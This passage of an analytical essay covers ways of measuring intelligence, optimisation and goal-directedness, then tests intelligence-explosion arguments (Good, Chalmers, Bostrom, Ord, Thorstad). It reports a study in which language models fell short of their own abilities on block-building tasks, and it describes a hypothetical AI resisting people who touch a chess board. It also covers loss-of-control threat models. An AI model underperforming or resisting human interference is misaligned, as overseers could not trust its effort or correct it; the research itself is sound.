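Dominitz and Manski also point out that averaging over weighted possibilities is only one reasonable way to judge a decision. We could instead judge it by its worst outcome, or by its largest *regret*, which is how far a choice falls short of the best one available in the same environment. Suppose a third agent earns 0.4 in each of the three environments in the table. It scores 0.16 on the first machine and 0.24 on the second, so it does not rank first on either. But its worst result is 0.4, while each of the other agents earns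 0 in at least one environment. Its largest regret is 0.6, compared with 1 for each of the others. By either standard, it is the best of the three.

However, neither standard works for all computable environments. Some environments give zero reward whatever the agent does, so every agent has a worst case of zero. Others give a reward of 1 only for one particular long sequence of actions. For any agent, we can find a sequence that it will almost never produce, so every agent's largest regret is as close to 1 as we like. A test that covers every computable task can therefore distinguish between agents only if some tasks count for more than others.

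Any such weights must also favour simplicity to some extent. If the weights add up to no more than 1, at most a thousand environments can have a weight above 1/1,000. Only finitely many environments are simpler than any given level, so the weights must eventually become tiny as complexity grows. This doesn't justify halving the weight for every extra bit or show that the real world is simple. Dominitz and Manski are therefore right that the weights need a better defence if we read them as probabilities.

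We could instead read them as a choice about what to test. Legg and Veness mention the possibility of a complex reference machine that resembles the real world, so that each challenge appears in the test about as often as it does in life. The scores would be more useful to people, but they would depend on what the test's designers knew about the world, which Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid.

### One quantity or many

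Other critics doubt that any choice of weights would be good enough. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. But they deny that there is a non-arbitrary way to combine the goals and environments into one number. If one way of combining them gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another that is about as plausible will give a very different figure.

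They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and surprisingly bad at others. People have strange gaps too. We can't detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and we would achieve very little at the bottom of the sea. So neither failure at a task we find obvious nor a high IQ test score is enough to show whether a system has general intelligence.

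Oldenburg and her colleagues describe this as a dispute between *realists*, who think intelligence is a single capacity that all systems have to some degree, and *pluralists*, who think it is many capacities with no common scale. Desert ants find their way home by tracking how far and in which directions they have walked. This works well in a desert without landmarks, but would work badly in a forest. A realist can say that ants and people solve the same problem, planning a route, in different ways. Pluralists answer that "planning a route" is our own description, and that an ant and a person face different problems.

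Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of pluralism. If each species can be judged only in its own surroundings, every surviving species is intelligent, so calling one intelligent no longer distinguishes it from the others.

No system does better than another at every computable task. This undermines the best defence of ranking, which is that a system that did better at every task would come out ahead however the results were weighted. Leike and Hutter proved that if two agents' behaviour differs in a way that affects their rewards, each does better than the other in some environment. Once the difference appears, such an environment rewards one agent for ever and the other never.

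But nobody cares about most of these environments. One system can be better than another at every task that matters to people, which is how Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine avoids the need for weights. Or it can be better at so many of these tasks that only very odd weights would reverse the order. Even Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible standard.

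### "From AGI to ASI"

Legg and Hutter returned to the score in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which they wrote with twelve colleagues at Google DeepMind. The paper discusses how AI might develop after it reaches human level. It defines AGI as a system about as good as the median person at most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually every task people care about. As a rough guide, such a group would be tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The date matters because a group with better technology might build an ASI and let it solve the problem.

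Genewein and colleagues use the Legg–Hutter score to justify definitions as coarse as these. They describe a continuum of intelligence that runs up to AIXI, and argue that exact thresholds are unnecessary as long as ASI is well above AGI. They say their use of the score is "not literal", and they calculate no scores. They suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could focus on tasks of current and future human interest.

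We can compare the intelligence of two systems without deciding how much counts as intelligent. But the comparison needs a scale, and the Legg–Hutter score gives a different one for each reference machine. The scale can also have a gap. Leike and Hutter describe a reference machine that gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment in which the first action determines whether the agent gets full reward forever or none. An agent that always makes the same first move in that environment scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, so improving it gradually would never produce a score in between.

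The definition of ASI depends less on how tasks are weighted, because it requires success at "virtually every task", much as Good's definition requires it at "all". If a machine beats the experts at 99 tasks out of 100, the remaining task would need more weight than most of the others put together to reverse the result. The definition of AGI depends more on the weights, because it requires median performance at only "most" tasks. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already, and they accept that progress may be uneven. If two systems each reach the human median on a different 60% of tasks, the weights determine whether either counts as AGI and which is closer to ASI.

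## Recognising optimisation when the goal is not given

In Legg and Hutter's test, rewards from the environment define the agent's goal, and Yudkowsky's measure starts from a preference ordering. In practice, we may only see what a system does. We have no list of preferences for a trading program or a colony of bacteria, but we may still want to know whether it is steering towards anything and, if so, what.

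We learn nothing about a system by finding a preference ordering on which it does well, because such an ordering always exists. If we toss a coin 20 times and then rank the resulting sequence above all others, the coin scores 20 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. A rock perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 to lying still and 0 to everything else.

Altair's *Draft: Detecting optimization* answers this objection by comparing it to a puzzle about coins. A fair coin is exactly as likely to land heads 20 times in a row as to produce any other sequence of 20 flips, yet 20 heads make us suspect the coin. Suppose we are initially 99.9% sure that the coin is fair and think there is a one in 10,000 chance that it always lands heads. A fair coin produces 20 heads about once in a million attempts, so after seeing them we should think it about 105 times as probable that the coin always lands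 heads as that it is fair.

If the coin produces a jumble instead, the fair coin remains about 10,000 times as probable as a coin rigged to give that exact jumble, even though the rigged coin would explain it perfectly. This follows if we divide the one-in-10,000 probability of a rigged coin among coins rigged for each of the roughly one million possible sequences. Similarly, a goal invented to fit one outcome is one of a vast number of such goals, so it should start with a tiny probability. Altair suggests using Kolmogorov complexity to give simpler goals a higher starting probability.

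This excludes most invented goals, but it doesn't distinguish optimisation from other kinds of regularity. A metal bar left alone reaches the same temperature all along its length, which is a very simple state, but few people would say the bar was optimising. Altair therefore suggests also testing whether the system reaches the same goal in other surroundings, and whether it contains things like sensors and a stored criterion.

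### Bottle caps and livers

A goal can be simple and still be the wrong one to attribute to a system. Daniel Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* criticises definitions that say a system optimises a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. A bottle cap meets such definitions, because it keeps water in the bottle far more reliably than no cap or a cap with a hole in it. But the cap is just a rigid object, designed by someone who wanted the water to stay in.

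Filan admitted that this example, which came from Demski, isn't very compelling, because we could call something an optimiser only if that is the simplest way to describe it. The liver is a harder case because it is complicated. Without it Filan would be unable to earn money, and given how the rest of the body works, it is hard to think of anything the liver could do that would make him much richer. Even so, it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimising his bank balance. One reader suggested that the liver affects income only through health, so we should call it a health optimiser.

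Filan's later *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* gives cases where definitions fail in the opposite way. For example, suppose a gardener waters some plants while a neighbour is ready to do it if the gardener doesn't. The plants would do just as well without the gardener, who is nevertheless trying to keep them alive.

Filan thinks a good definition should refer to a system's internal workings. People who train a neural network may unknowingly produce one that does its own optimisation, and they would want to find out before running it. In a later review of the essay, Filan knew of no definition that made this possible.

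### Returning to the target

In 2020 Alex Flint proposed a definition based on how a system responds to disturbance. An *optimising system* tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the *basin of attraction*. It still tends to move towards the same targets if something disturbs it along the way.

One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by making $(x^2-2)^2$ as small as possible. It repeatedly moves its estimate a little way downhill. If each step is 0.05 times the slope, an estimate of 1 becomes 1.2, then 1.33, then 1.39. If someone changes the estimate to 0.5 partway through, it becomes 0.68, 0.88 and 1.10, and is soon close to 1.41 again. Flint says that the first guess can be any number, but a guess of −1 leads to −1.41, so it lies outside the basin.

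Builders and their materials also form an optimising system. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day. Billiard balls don't qualify, because moving one while they are rolling changes where they all come to rest. A satellite doesn't qualify either, because it stays in its new orbit after a push.

A ball in a bowl counts as an optimising system under Flint's definition, since it rolls to the bottom from anywhere inside and returns after a nudge. A barrier would stop the ball, but a robot programmed to get it to the bottom could lift it over. Flint therefore treats optimisation as a matter of degree. A system is more robust if it can overcome more kinds of disturbance, and larger ones. But the robot also introduces weaknesses, because a single wrong digit in its memory might disable it. Flint gives no rule for combining these strengths and weaknesses into one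 score.

A thermostat passes the test too, if we count the heater and the room as part of the system. On a cold night the room ends up near 20 degrees whether it starts at 10 or 25, and it recovers after someone opens a window for a while. Unlike the ball, the thermostat is easy to redirect, a property Flint calls *retargetability*. Turning the dial gives it a new target, and so does making its sensor read too low.

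The bottle cap does not meet the definition. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target is no smaller than the basin, and a drop that gets out has no tendency to return. The definition also excludes the goal we invented for the rock. If we move the rock a metre, it stays in the new place, so its old position was not a target.

However, this condition also excludes some systems we would want to include. A reader imagined a highly capable AI that wants only to keep a chess set exactly as it is, and loses interest if anyone disturbs it. Its target is also no smaller than its basin, yet it might go to great lengths to stop people from touching the board. In a comment on Filan's essay, another reader described a superintelligent bottle cap that has its own factory and that nobody could remove from its bottle. This cap differs from an ordinary one in that it would withstand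 more attempts to remove it.

Flint avoids the problem of the liver by applying the definition only to whole systems. A tree grows towards its full size even if we cut off a branch, but it is not divided into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. Asking whether the liver is the optimiser is like asking whether the fuel pump is the part of a car that does the moving. Considering only the whole system is reasonable for trees, but people concerned about AI often want to know which part of a system to inspect or switch off.

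The definition also depends on how we describe the possible configurations. Suppose a program sets one binary digit to zero, whatever it was before. If we add 100 irrelevant digits that the program also sets to zero, its basin becomes 2<sup>100</sup> times as large while the target is still a single configuration, so by this standard a trivial program can look like an extremely powerful optimiser.

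### Optimisation and agency

Altair's research group, Dovetail, accepts that things like the rolling ball are optimisers. Its page *Defining optimization* calls them "boring" and says the more interesting optimisers are agents. Dovetail considers agents especially dangerous because, unlike the ball, they are trying to bring about the changes they cause.

Altair defines optimisation as movement up an ordering of states, which need not be anyone's preferences. *Draft: Introduction to optimization* describes space probes that land on a foggy planet and roll to the bottom of a crater, and a rocket that carries samples back to Earth. The probes and the rocket both end up in a small set of states, but almost any round object would reach the bottom of the crater, while the rocket needs sensors, engines and a computer that work together.

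As Altair argued in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, an agent has to choose between gambles, so it needs utilities as well as a ranking. A program that only moves downhill does not make such choices.

One reader doubted that this separates agents from other optimisers. If a ball falls into a large hole ten times as often as into a small one, we could use those frequencies to give the holes utilities too. But the reader noticed that it would be circular to derive the utilities from the ball's behaviour and then use them to measure how well it optimises. Another reader thought having a utility function couldn't be what makes something an agent, since everything has a trivial one.

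Wentworth suggested looking only at effects on distant things. In a comment on *Optimization at a Distance*, he wrote that a rock arguably optimises itself, but if we throw it into a room, the room stays much the same.

### Agents and devices

We can also ask whether attributing a goal to a system helps us predict what it does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished between explaining something physically, as we do with planets, and explaining it by its beliefs and goals, as we do with animals. Orseau, McGill and Legg formalised this distinction in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They describe a *device* by how its inputs lead to its outputs and an *agent* by the function it optimises, then use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each description is, given the system's behaviour.

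As a simplified example, suppose an object moves around a grid of 256 squares. We place it on ten squares in turn, each in the same row or column as one particular square, and every time it moves straight towards that square. To describe it as a device, we could list a direction for each starting square. There are four possible directions, so each entry takes 2 bits and the list of ten takes 20 bits. To describe it as an agent, we only need to say which square it wants to reach, which takes 8 bits. If each extra bit halves a description's initial probability, the agent description is 2<sup>12</sup>, or 4,096, times as probable.

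But if all ten starting points were to the left of the target, the rule "always move right" would explain the behaviour in 2 bits. The device description would be 64 times as probable as the agent description. We could test the device description by placing the object to the right of the target.

The same method rules out trivial goals. A utility function that lists what the object must do on every square is at least as long as the device description, so treating the list as a goal does not shorten the description. But description lengths depend on the language we use, as they do in the Legg–Hutter score, so Orseau and his colleagues call their definition of agency "relative".

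### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett's idea, but treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares how well two hypotheses predict a system's behaviour: that it is pursuing a particular goal with some level of skill, and that it acts at random.

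To avoid assuming that the system is perfect, they consider every average utility it could achieve. For each one, they find the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the model assumes nothing about the system except its goal and how well it does. They then use whichever model predicts the actual behaviour best. For a single choice between $n$ options, the measure in bits is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_u(\pi) = \max_q E_\pi[\log_2 q(d \mid s)] + \log_2 n,$$

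where $\pi$ is the system's actual behaviour, $s$ is what it observes, $d$ is what it does and $q$ is one of the models. For a series of choices, we add up the terms for each one.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model also gives an 80% chance to going towards the cheese, so its average score is −0.72 bits, the same as for the AI that honestly reported 80%. Random guessing scores −1, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.28 bits. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 1 bit and one that moves at random scores 0. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give 0.19 and a maximum of 0.69.)

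A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because its behaviour is just as easy to predict from the cheese. Shifting or rescaling the utility function doesn't change the score, and a system always scores 0 for a goal it can't affect.

If we don't know the goal, we can calculate the measure for every utility function in some class and take the highest result. If the mouse's utility depends only on the cheese, there are three possibilities: it wants the cheese, wants to avoid it, or doesn't care.

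The score depends on what we allow the goals to be about. Suppose a mouse always turns right, wherever the cheese is. It gets the cheese half the time, so no goal involving only the cheese predicts its movements better than chance, and it scores 0. But if we allow goals about the movement itself, "turn right" predicts it perfectly and the mouse scores 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues point out that, if such goals are allowed, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score. They therefore consider only goals about the results of actions. For the same reason, they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little.

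They tested the measure on a simulated agent in a 4-by-10 grid, with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. The agent always followed the best policy for reaching a goal region of one to four squares. The table shows its scores, in natural logarithms, for its real goal and for the best-fitting goal that a neural network could find.

| Length of goal region | Score for real goal | Score for best-fitting goal |
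|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger region is easier to reach, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying, and the first score mostly falls. The second stays high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and "reach those squares" predicts its route better than its real goal does. Here the measure correctly detects that the agent is pursuing something, but the goal it finds is too narrow. In the first row, the best-fitting goal scores lower than the real one, which shouldn't happen if the search is thorough. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their search may miss the best goal, so the score it gives is only a lower limit.

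In a second experiment, some of the agent's moves were random. The score for the best-fitting goal was 26.1 with 10% random moves and fell, as expected, to 2.9 with 50% and 0.09 with 90%. The score for the real goal was only 2.4 even with 10% random moves, probably because a few bad steps beside a cliff lowered the agent's average reward so much that it looked hardly better than a random agent.

A low score may also mean that we chose the wrong variables. A mouse that ignores cheese might be highly goal-directed towards water. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe the measure as showing how much *evidence* of goal-directedness the chosen variables provide. They also warn that a goal may fit a system's behaviour in familiar situations but fail to predict what it does in new ones.

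### Effort in language models

A language model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may not be making full use of it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They gave each model a goal and measured how much of its ability it used to pursue it:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance at full ability} - \text{random performance}}.$$

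A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allowed, even if the result was poor, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

Their tasks used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the readings had a typical error of about 10%. If one block were 8 centimetres tall and another 9, a model that measured each once would mistake the shorter block for the taller about 20% of the time. After nine readings each, it would do so less than 1% of the time.

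To estimate a model's full ability, Everitt and colleagues asked it only to measure a single block. They recorded its errors and simulated the towers it would build if it measured just as carefully during the larger task. Suppose two blocks picked at random from four make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the best two make one of 17. If a model measures well enough to build towers averaging 16.8 centimetres but its actual towers average 16.2, its goal-directedness is (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or 0.67.

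The other tasks were to work out how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build those towers despite distractions and random mishaps, and to do all of this without knowing the heights in advance. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task for three, four and five blocks.

Most of the models fell short of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building towers when that was their only task,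 but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order on a test of how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse. The Gemini models generally did better when they did the subtasks one after another in a single conversation than when they did the full task, even though long conversations can make a model less accurate.

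This is good evidence that the models could do better than they did, but less clear evidence of what they were aiming for. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to give short answers and finish quickly. A model that stops measuring early might be pursuing that goal very effectively. The experimenters choose the goal in advance, which keeps their measure from picking out trivial goals but also means it can't detect any other goal a model might have. The models are also far behind those of late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

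*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness depends partly on the observer. MacDermott and Everitt had to choose the mouse's possible goals or the model's task, which supports this claim to some extent. But once an observer has made that choice, the behaviour determines the score.

### Search efficiency in living things

Robert Chis-Ciure and the biologist Michael Levin proposed a measure in 2025 that applies to organisms without brains. They treat an organism as searching for a solution to a problem, and compare the cost of its search with the cost of a blind one:

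$$K = \log_{10}\frac{\text{cost of blind search}}{\text{cost of the organism's search}}.$$

A score of 1 means the organism is ten times as efficient as blind search, and a score of 2 means a hundred times.

Unlike Yudkowsky's bits, this measure accounts for resources. Suppose a lock has a million possible codes, and blind search tries one at random every second, sometimes repeating codes, so that it takes a million seconds on average. A locksmith who opens the lock in ten minutes is about 1,700 times as fast and scores 3.2. A machine that tries every code once, in order, needs half a million seconds on average and scores only 0.3. In bits, the two get the same score because both open the lock.

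Chis-Ciure and Levin estimated that an amoeba following a chemical trail is about 200 times as efficient as one that wanders at random, which is a score of about 2.3. They also studied a flatworm that loses its head in a barium solution and grows a new one that can tolerate barium, and put its advantage over blind search at around 10<sup>21</sup>. Their assumptions were intended to underestimate both organisms.

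The flatworm's score is so large because its problem has so many possible solutions. If an animal has 20,000 genes and must adjust the right five, there are about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> sets of five to choose from. If only 1,000 genes could plausibly matter, there are about 8 × 10<sup>12</sup>, and the score falls by more than 6 even though the animal has done the same thing. Like Yudkowsky's measure, the score depends heavily on the baseline.

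Calculating the measure also requires a goal. Biologists have good reasons to think an amoeba is looking for food, but those reasons come from watching amoebae, not from the formula. Suppose a marble starts at the rim of a bowl, 100 steps from the bottom. If it moved inwards or outwards at random, it would take 10,000 steps on average to reach the bottom. It rolls straight down in 100, which gives it a score of 2, almost as high as the amoeba's. To tell them apart, we would have to put obstacles in their way and see which can find a way round.

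## What the arguments about AI risk need from these concepts

An argument about AI risk needs a scale of intelligence if any premise depends on *how much* better one system is than another, but not if its premises only rank systems. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion has premises of both kinds. The argument that machines may pursue harmful goals depends less on the size of the differences between systems than on using "intelligence" in the same sense throughout.

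### Where a ranking is enough

Good's argument has five steps:

1. People will build a machine that surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine can design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines can design better ones still, and so on.
5. So machines will leave human intelligence far behind.

Chalmers explains how to get from step 3 to step 4. People designed the first machine, so it is no better than the best machine people can design. But the machine is a better designer than people are, so it can design a machine better than that, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning applies to the machine it designs. The argument doesn't require units of intelligence, but it assumes that more intelligent systems are always better designers and that there is always something better to design.

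Step 5 requires more, because a series of machines can keep improving without ever improving much in total. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) raises the same problem of shrinking improvements that McDermott raised with Chalmers, and here too, whether the improvements shrink depends on the choice of scale.

A defender of Good can avoid this problem by naming a landmark, such as a machine that can do all the work of a large research laboratory, and arguing that the series will pass it. Chalmers defines a superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This definition compares the sizes of two gaps, which a ranking does not measure.

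### Proportional gains

Chalmers supports the later steps with a *proportionality thesis*: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If one designer is 10% more intelligent than another, the best machine it can design is at least 10% more intelligent than the best machine the other can design.

Percentages make sense only on scales with a real zero. A rise from 10°C to 11°C looks like 10%, but in Fahrenheit the same rise is from 50 to 51.8 degrees, or 3.6%. Both are *interval* scales, with meaningful differences but an arbitrary zero. Length and waiting time are *ratio* scales, which have a real zero, so "10% longer" means the same in any unit. A ranking is an *ordinal* scale, with neither meaningful differences nor a real zero. IQ scores have no real zero, so someone with an IQ of 110 is not 10% more intelligent than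 someone with an IQ of 100.

Suppose that the best machine any machine can design has twice its designer's score, so that successive machines score 2, 4, 8 and 16. The machine that scores 4 is twice as intelligent as the one that scores 2, and the best machine it can design (8) is twice as intelligent as the best the other can design (4). The proportionality thesis therefore holds, and scores grow exponentially.

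Taking the base-2 logarithm of each score gives 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the scores now rise linearly. The second machine is still twice as intelligent as the first, but the best machine it can design is only one and a half times as intelligent as the best the first can design. The thesis therefore fails on this scale, even though the machines are the same.

Chalmers accepts that his argument almost certainly fails for some rescaled measure of intelligence, and restricts it to measures that fit our intuitions well enough. But intuition may not help much here. People agree that Einstein was more intelligent than a mouse, but few have a firm view on whether he was a hundred or a million times as intelligent.

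Real data have the same problem. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of chess ratings, which are logarithms of a more basic number, a player's strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one will beat the other, and every 400 rating points multiply those odds by ten. Suppose a program gains 400 points per decade, and ignore draws:

| Decade | Program's rating | Odds of beating a player rated 2,000 | Share of games won |
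|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2,400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 2,800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 3 | 3,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The three columns describe the same games, but the rating rises in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially and the share of games won flattens out.

Ord points out that growth to infinity by a finite date survives this sort of relabelling, because the quantity's logarithm also becomes infinite on that date. However, a measure with a ceiling, such as the share of games won, would only reach its ceiling then. Ord is also not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite.

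Time, at least, has good units. Ord uses the term *generation time* for how long one cycle of improvement takes. In a model by Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. If every generation took at least six months, at most eight would fit, and the total gain would be finite however large each improvement was.

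Ord proves that growth to infinity requires generation times to shrink towards zero quickly enough, and considers this highly unlikely because tasks such as training a model take some minimum time. We can measure generation times without agreeing on a scale of intelligence.

### Bostrom's formula

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a formula for how quickly a machine's intelligence would grow:

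$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}.$$

"Optimisation power" here means the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. It differs from Yudkowsky's measure in bits, which describes how small a target a system has hit. Recalcitrance is the effort it takes to raise intelligence by one more unit. Given these meanings, the formula is true by definition, so people can disagree only about how the two quantities will change.

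Bostrom supposes that engineers put in constant effort and that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months. Each extra unit of capacity then takes less effort than the last, so recalcitrance falls as $1/I$, where $I$ is the system's intelligence. If the system later contributes effort in proportion to its intelligence, on top of the engineers' constant effort $c$, then in suitable units

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{c+I}{1/I} = (c+I)\,I.$$

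If the system starts by contributing as much as the engineers do, its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. If recalcitrance stopped falling at the start, the thousandfold growth would take more than 13 years.

But whether recalcitrance has been falling depends on the scale used to measure capacity. On a logarithmic scale, the system has gained the same amount every 18 months for the same effort, so recalcitrance has been constant. The explosion then depends on assuming that a system with twice the original capacity contributes twice as much design effort. This is a claim about how much useful work the system does, and nobody can test it without saying what "capacity" measures.

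### Thorstad's criticism and the replies

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent concept, but objects to the assumption that it will grow so fast for so long. Many growth rates that look explosive don't last. A 1960 model projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but the actual population is a little over 8 billion.

One reason for slower growth is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Bottlenecks are another reason. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's work became instantaneous and the rest stayed the same, the algorithm would run only ten times as fast.

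Thorstad also thinks Bostrom misreads the history of computing. Keeping up the pace of improvement in computer chips took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, so effort was not constant. Intelligence has not kept pace with hardware either. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, so if intelligence had grown at the same rate, computers would be 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad asks in what sense that could be true, and why intelligence in that sense would make a machine a better designer.

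Chalmers had defended proportionality by observing that Alan Turing designed a computer, whereas an average person would have produced nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Also, many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

Thorstad's evidence also depends on the choice of scale. He cites research that found exponential growth in computing power but at best linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The gains in chess and Go are linear in ratings, but they would be exponential if strength were measured by the odds of winning. Thorstad invites his opponents to supply measures that grow exponentially, and odds are such a measure. But choosing odds because they grow exponentially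 would be no better than choosing ratings because they don't. A change of scale is harder to justify for weather forecasts, because people have their own reasons to care about degrees of error and days of warning.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the Singularity*, reply to critics such as Thorstad by separating a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still change AI capabilities within a short time in ways that matter for safety. Stating such a claim requires a landmark capability, such as the ability to break into most computer networks, and a date, but not a growth curve.

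Falling research productivity doesn't rule out faster growth either. Ord describes a model from economics in which technology $A$ improves at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}.$$

Here $L$ is the amount of research labour and $\delta$ is a constant. A value of $\lambda$ below 1 means that researchers duplicate some of one another's work, and a larger $\beta$ means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and $A$ is the AI's computational efficiency. Doubling $A$ then doubles the labour, so $A$ grows at a rate proportional to $A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$. If $\lambda$ is 0.8 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the exponent is 1.3 and growth is faster than exponential, even though ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is 1 instead, the exponent is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential.

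*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds a bottleneck to a model of this kind, because some research tasks still need people. Whether an explosion occurs then depends on the slower of two processes: the growth of effective computing power and the decline in the share of tasks that only people can do. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* still holds that falling research productivity undercuts forecasts of explosive growth. These models at least show which quantities the two sides would have to measure.

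However, they get their units by measuring something other than intelligence. Computational efficiency has a real zero, since it is the amount of work a system does with a given amount of computing. Ord notes that a rise in efficiency is a "labour explosion", which adds workers without making them cleverer. A reader of Kirk-Giannini's post about *Rebooting the Singularity* doubted that twice as many copies of an AI would do twice as much research, because they would all have the same blind spots. Kirk-Giannini replied that copying an excellent engineer could be better than hiring more people, since each new hire would probably be less able than the engineer.

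### Returns on reinvestment

Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It uses two abilities, G and H. A system with more of G is proportionately better at creating systems that have G. H is an ability people care about, and a system with enough of G will have as much of H as we like. For example, G might be skill at programming and H some kind of reasoning. To state the link between G and H, we need little more than a ranking of systems by each ability, but "proportionately" still requires a scale for G. A scale is easier to find for programming than for intelligence, because we can count, for example, the programs a system completes in a day.

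Chalmers thinks the likeliest obstacle has nothing to do with scales. People, or the machines themselves, may choose not to build the next system.

Yudkowsky took a similar approach in 2013. He asked what *returns* an AI would get from reinvesting its improvements in further improvement, using the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction dies out if $k$, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron, is below 1, and grows if $k$ is above 1. In Fermi's reactor $k$ was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down after 28 minutes.

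The reaction was that slow only because a few of the neutrons were emitted late. With the same $k$ and no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Ord's generation time matters for the same reason, since the speed of growth depends on the time between generations as well as on $k$.

The input and output are both neutrons, so $k$ is a ratio that doesn't require a scale of how good a reactor is. A version for AI would also have to measure input and output in the same unit. If 1,000 hours of AI research led to improvements that saved 1,100 hours of equally good research, $k$ would be 1.1.

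Yudkowsky describes three possibilities. If $k$ is well below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. For example, a program that puts in a million units of work might gain only the logarithm of that amount, about 20 units. Reinvesting those 20 would raise the gain by less than a ten-thousandth of a unit. If $k$ is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the economy gradually. If $k$ is far above 1 and the returns come quickly, there is an intelligence explosion.

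Fermi calculated in advance that his reactor would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. Yudkowsky doesn't expect that kind of precision for AI, because nobody understands thinking as well as Fermi understood uranium. In the section "Three Steps Toward Formality", he develops his proposal to write down curves of returns and test them against history.

Part of his evidence against steeply diminishing returns is that evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits that this argument is "incredibly oversimplified". It also assumes that the two steps were roughly similar in size, which again requires a scale.

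### Two senses of intelligence

Even a very fast explosion would be much less worrying if the machines wanted what we want. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon examine the usual argument that they might not, which runs roughly as follows:

1. AI may become superintelligent, and people would then lose control of it.
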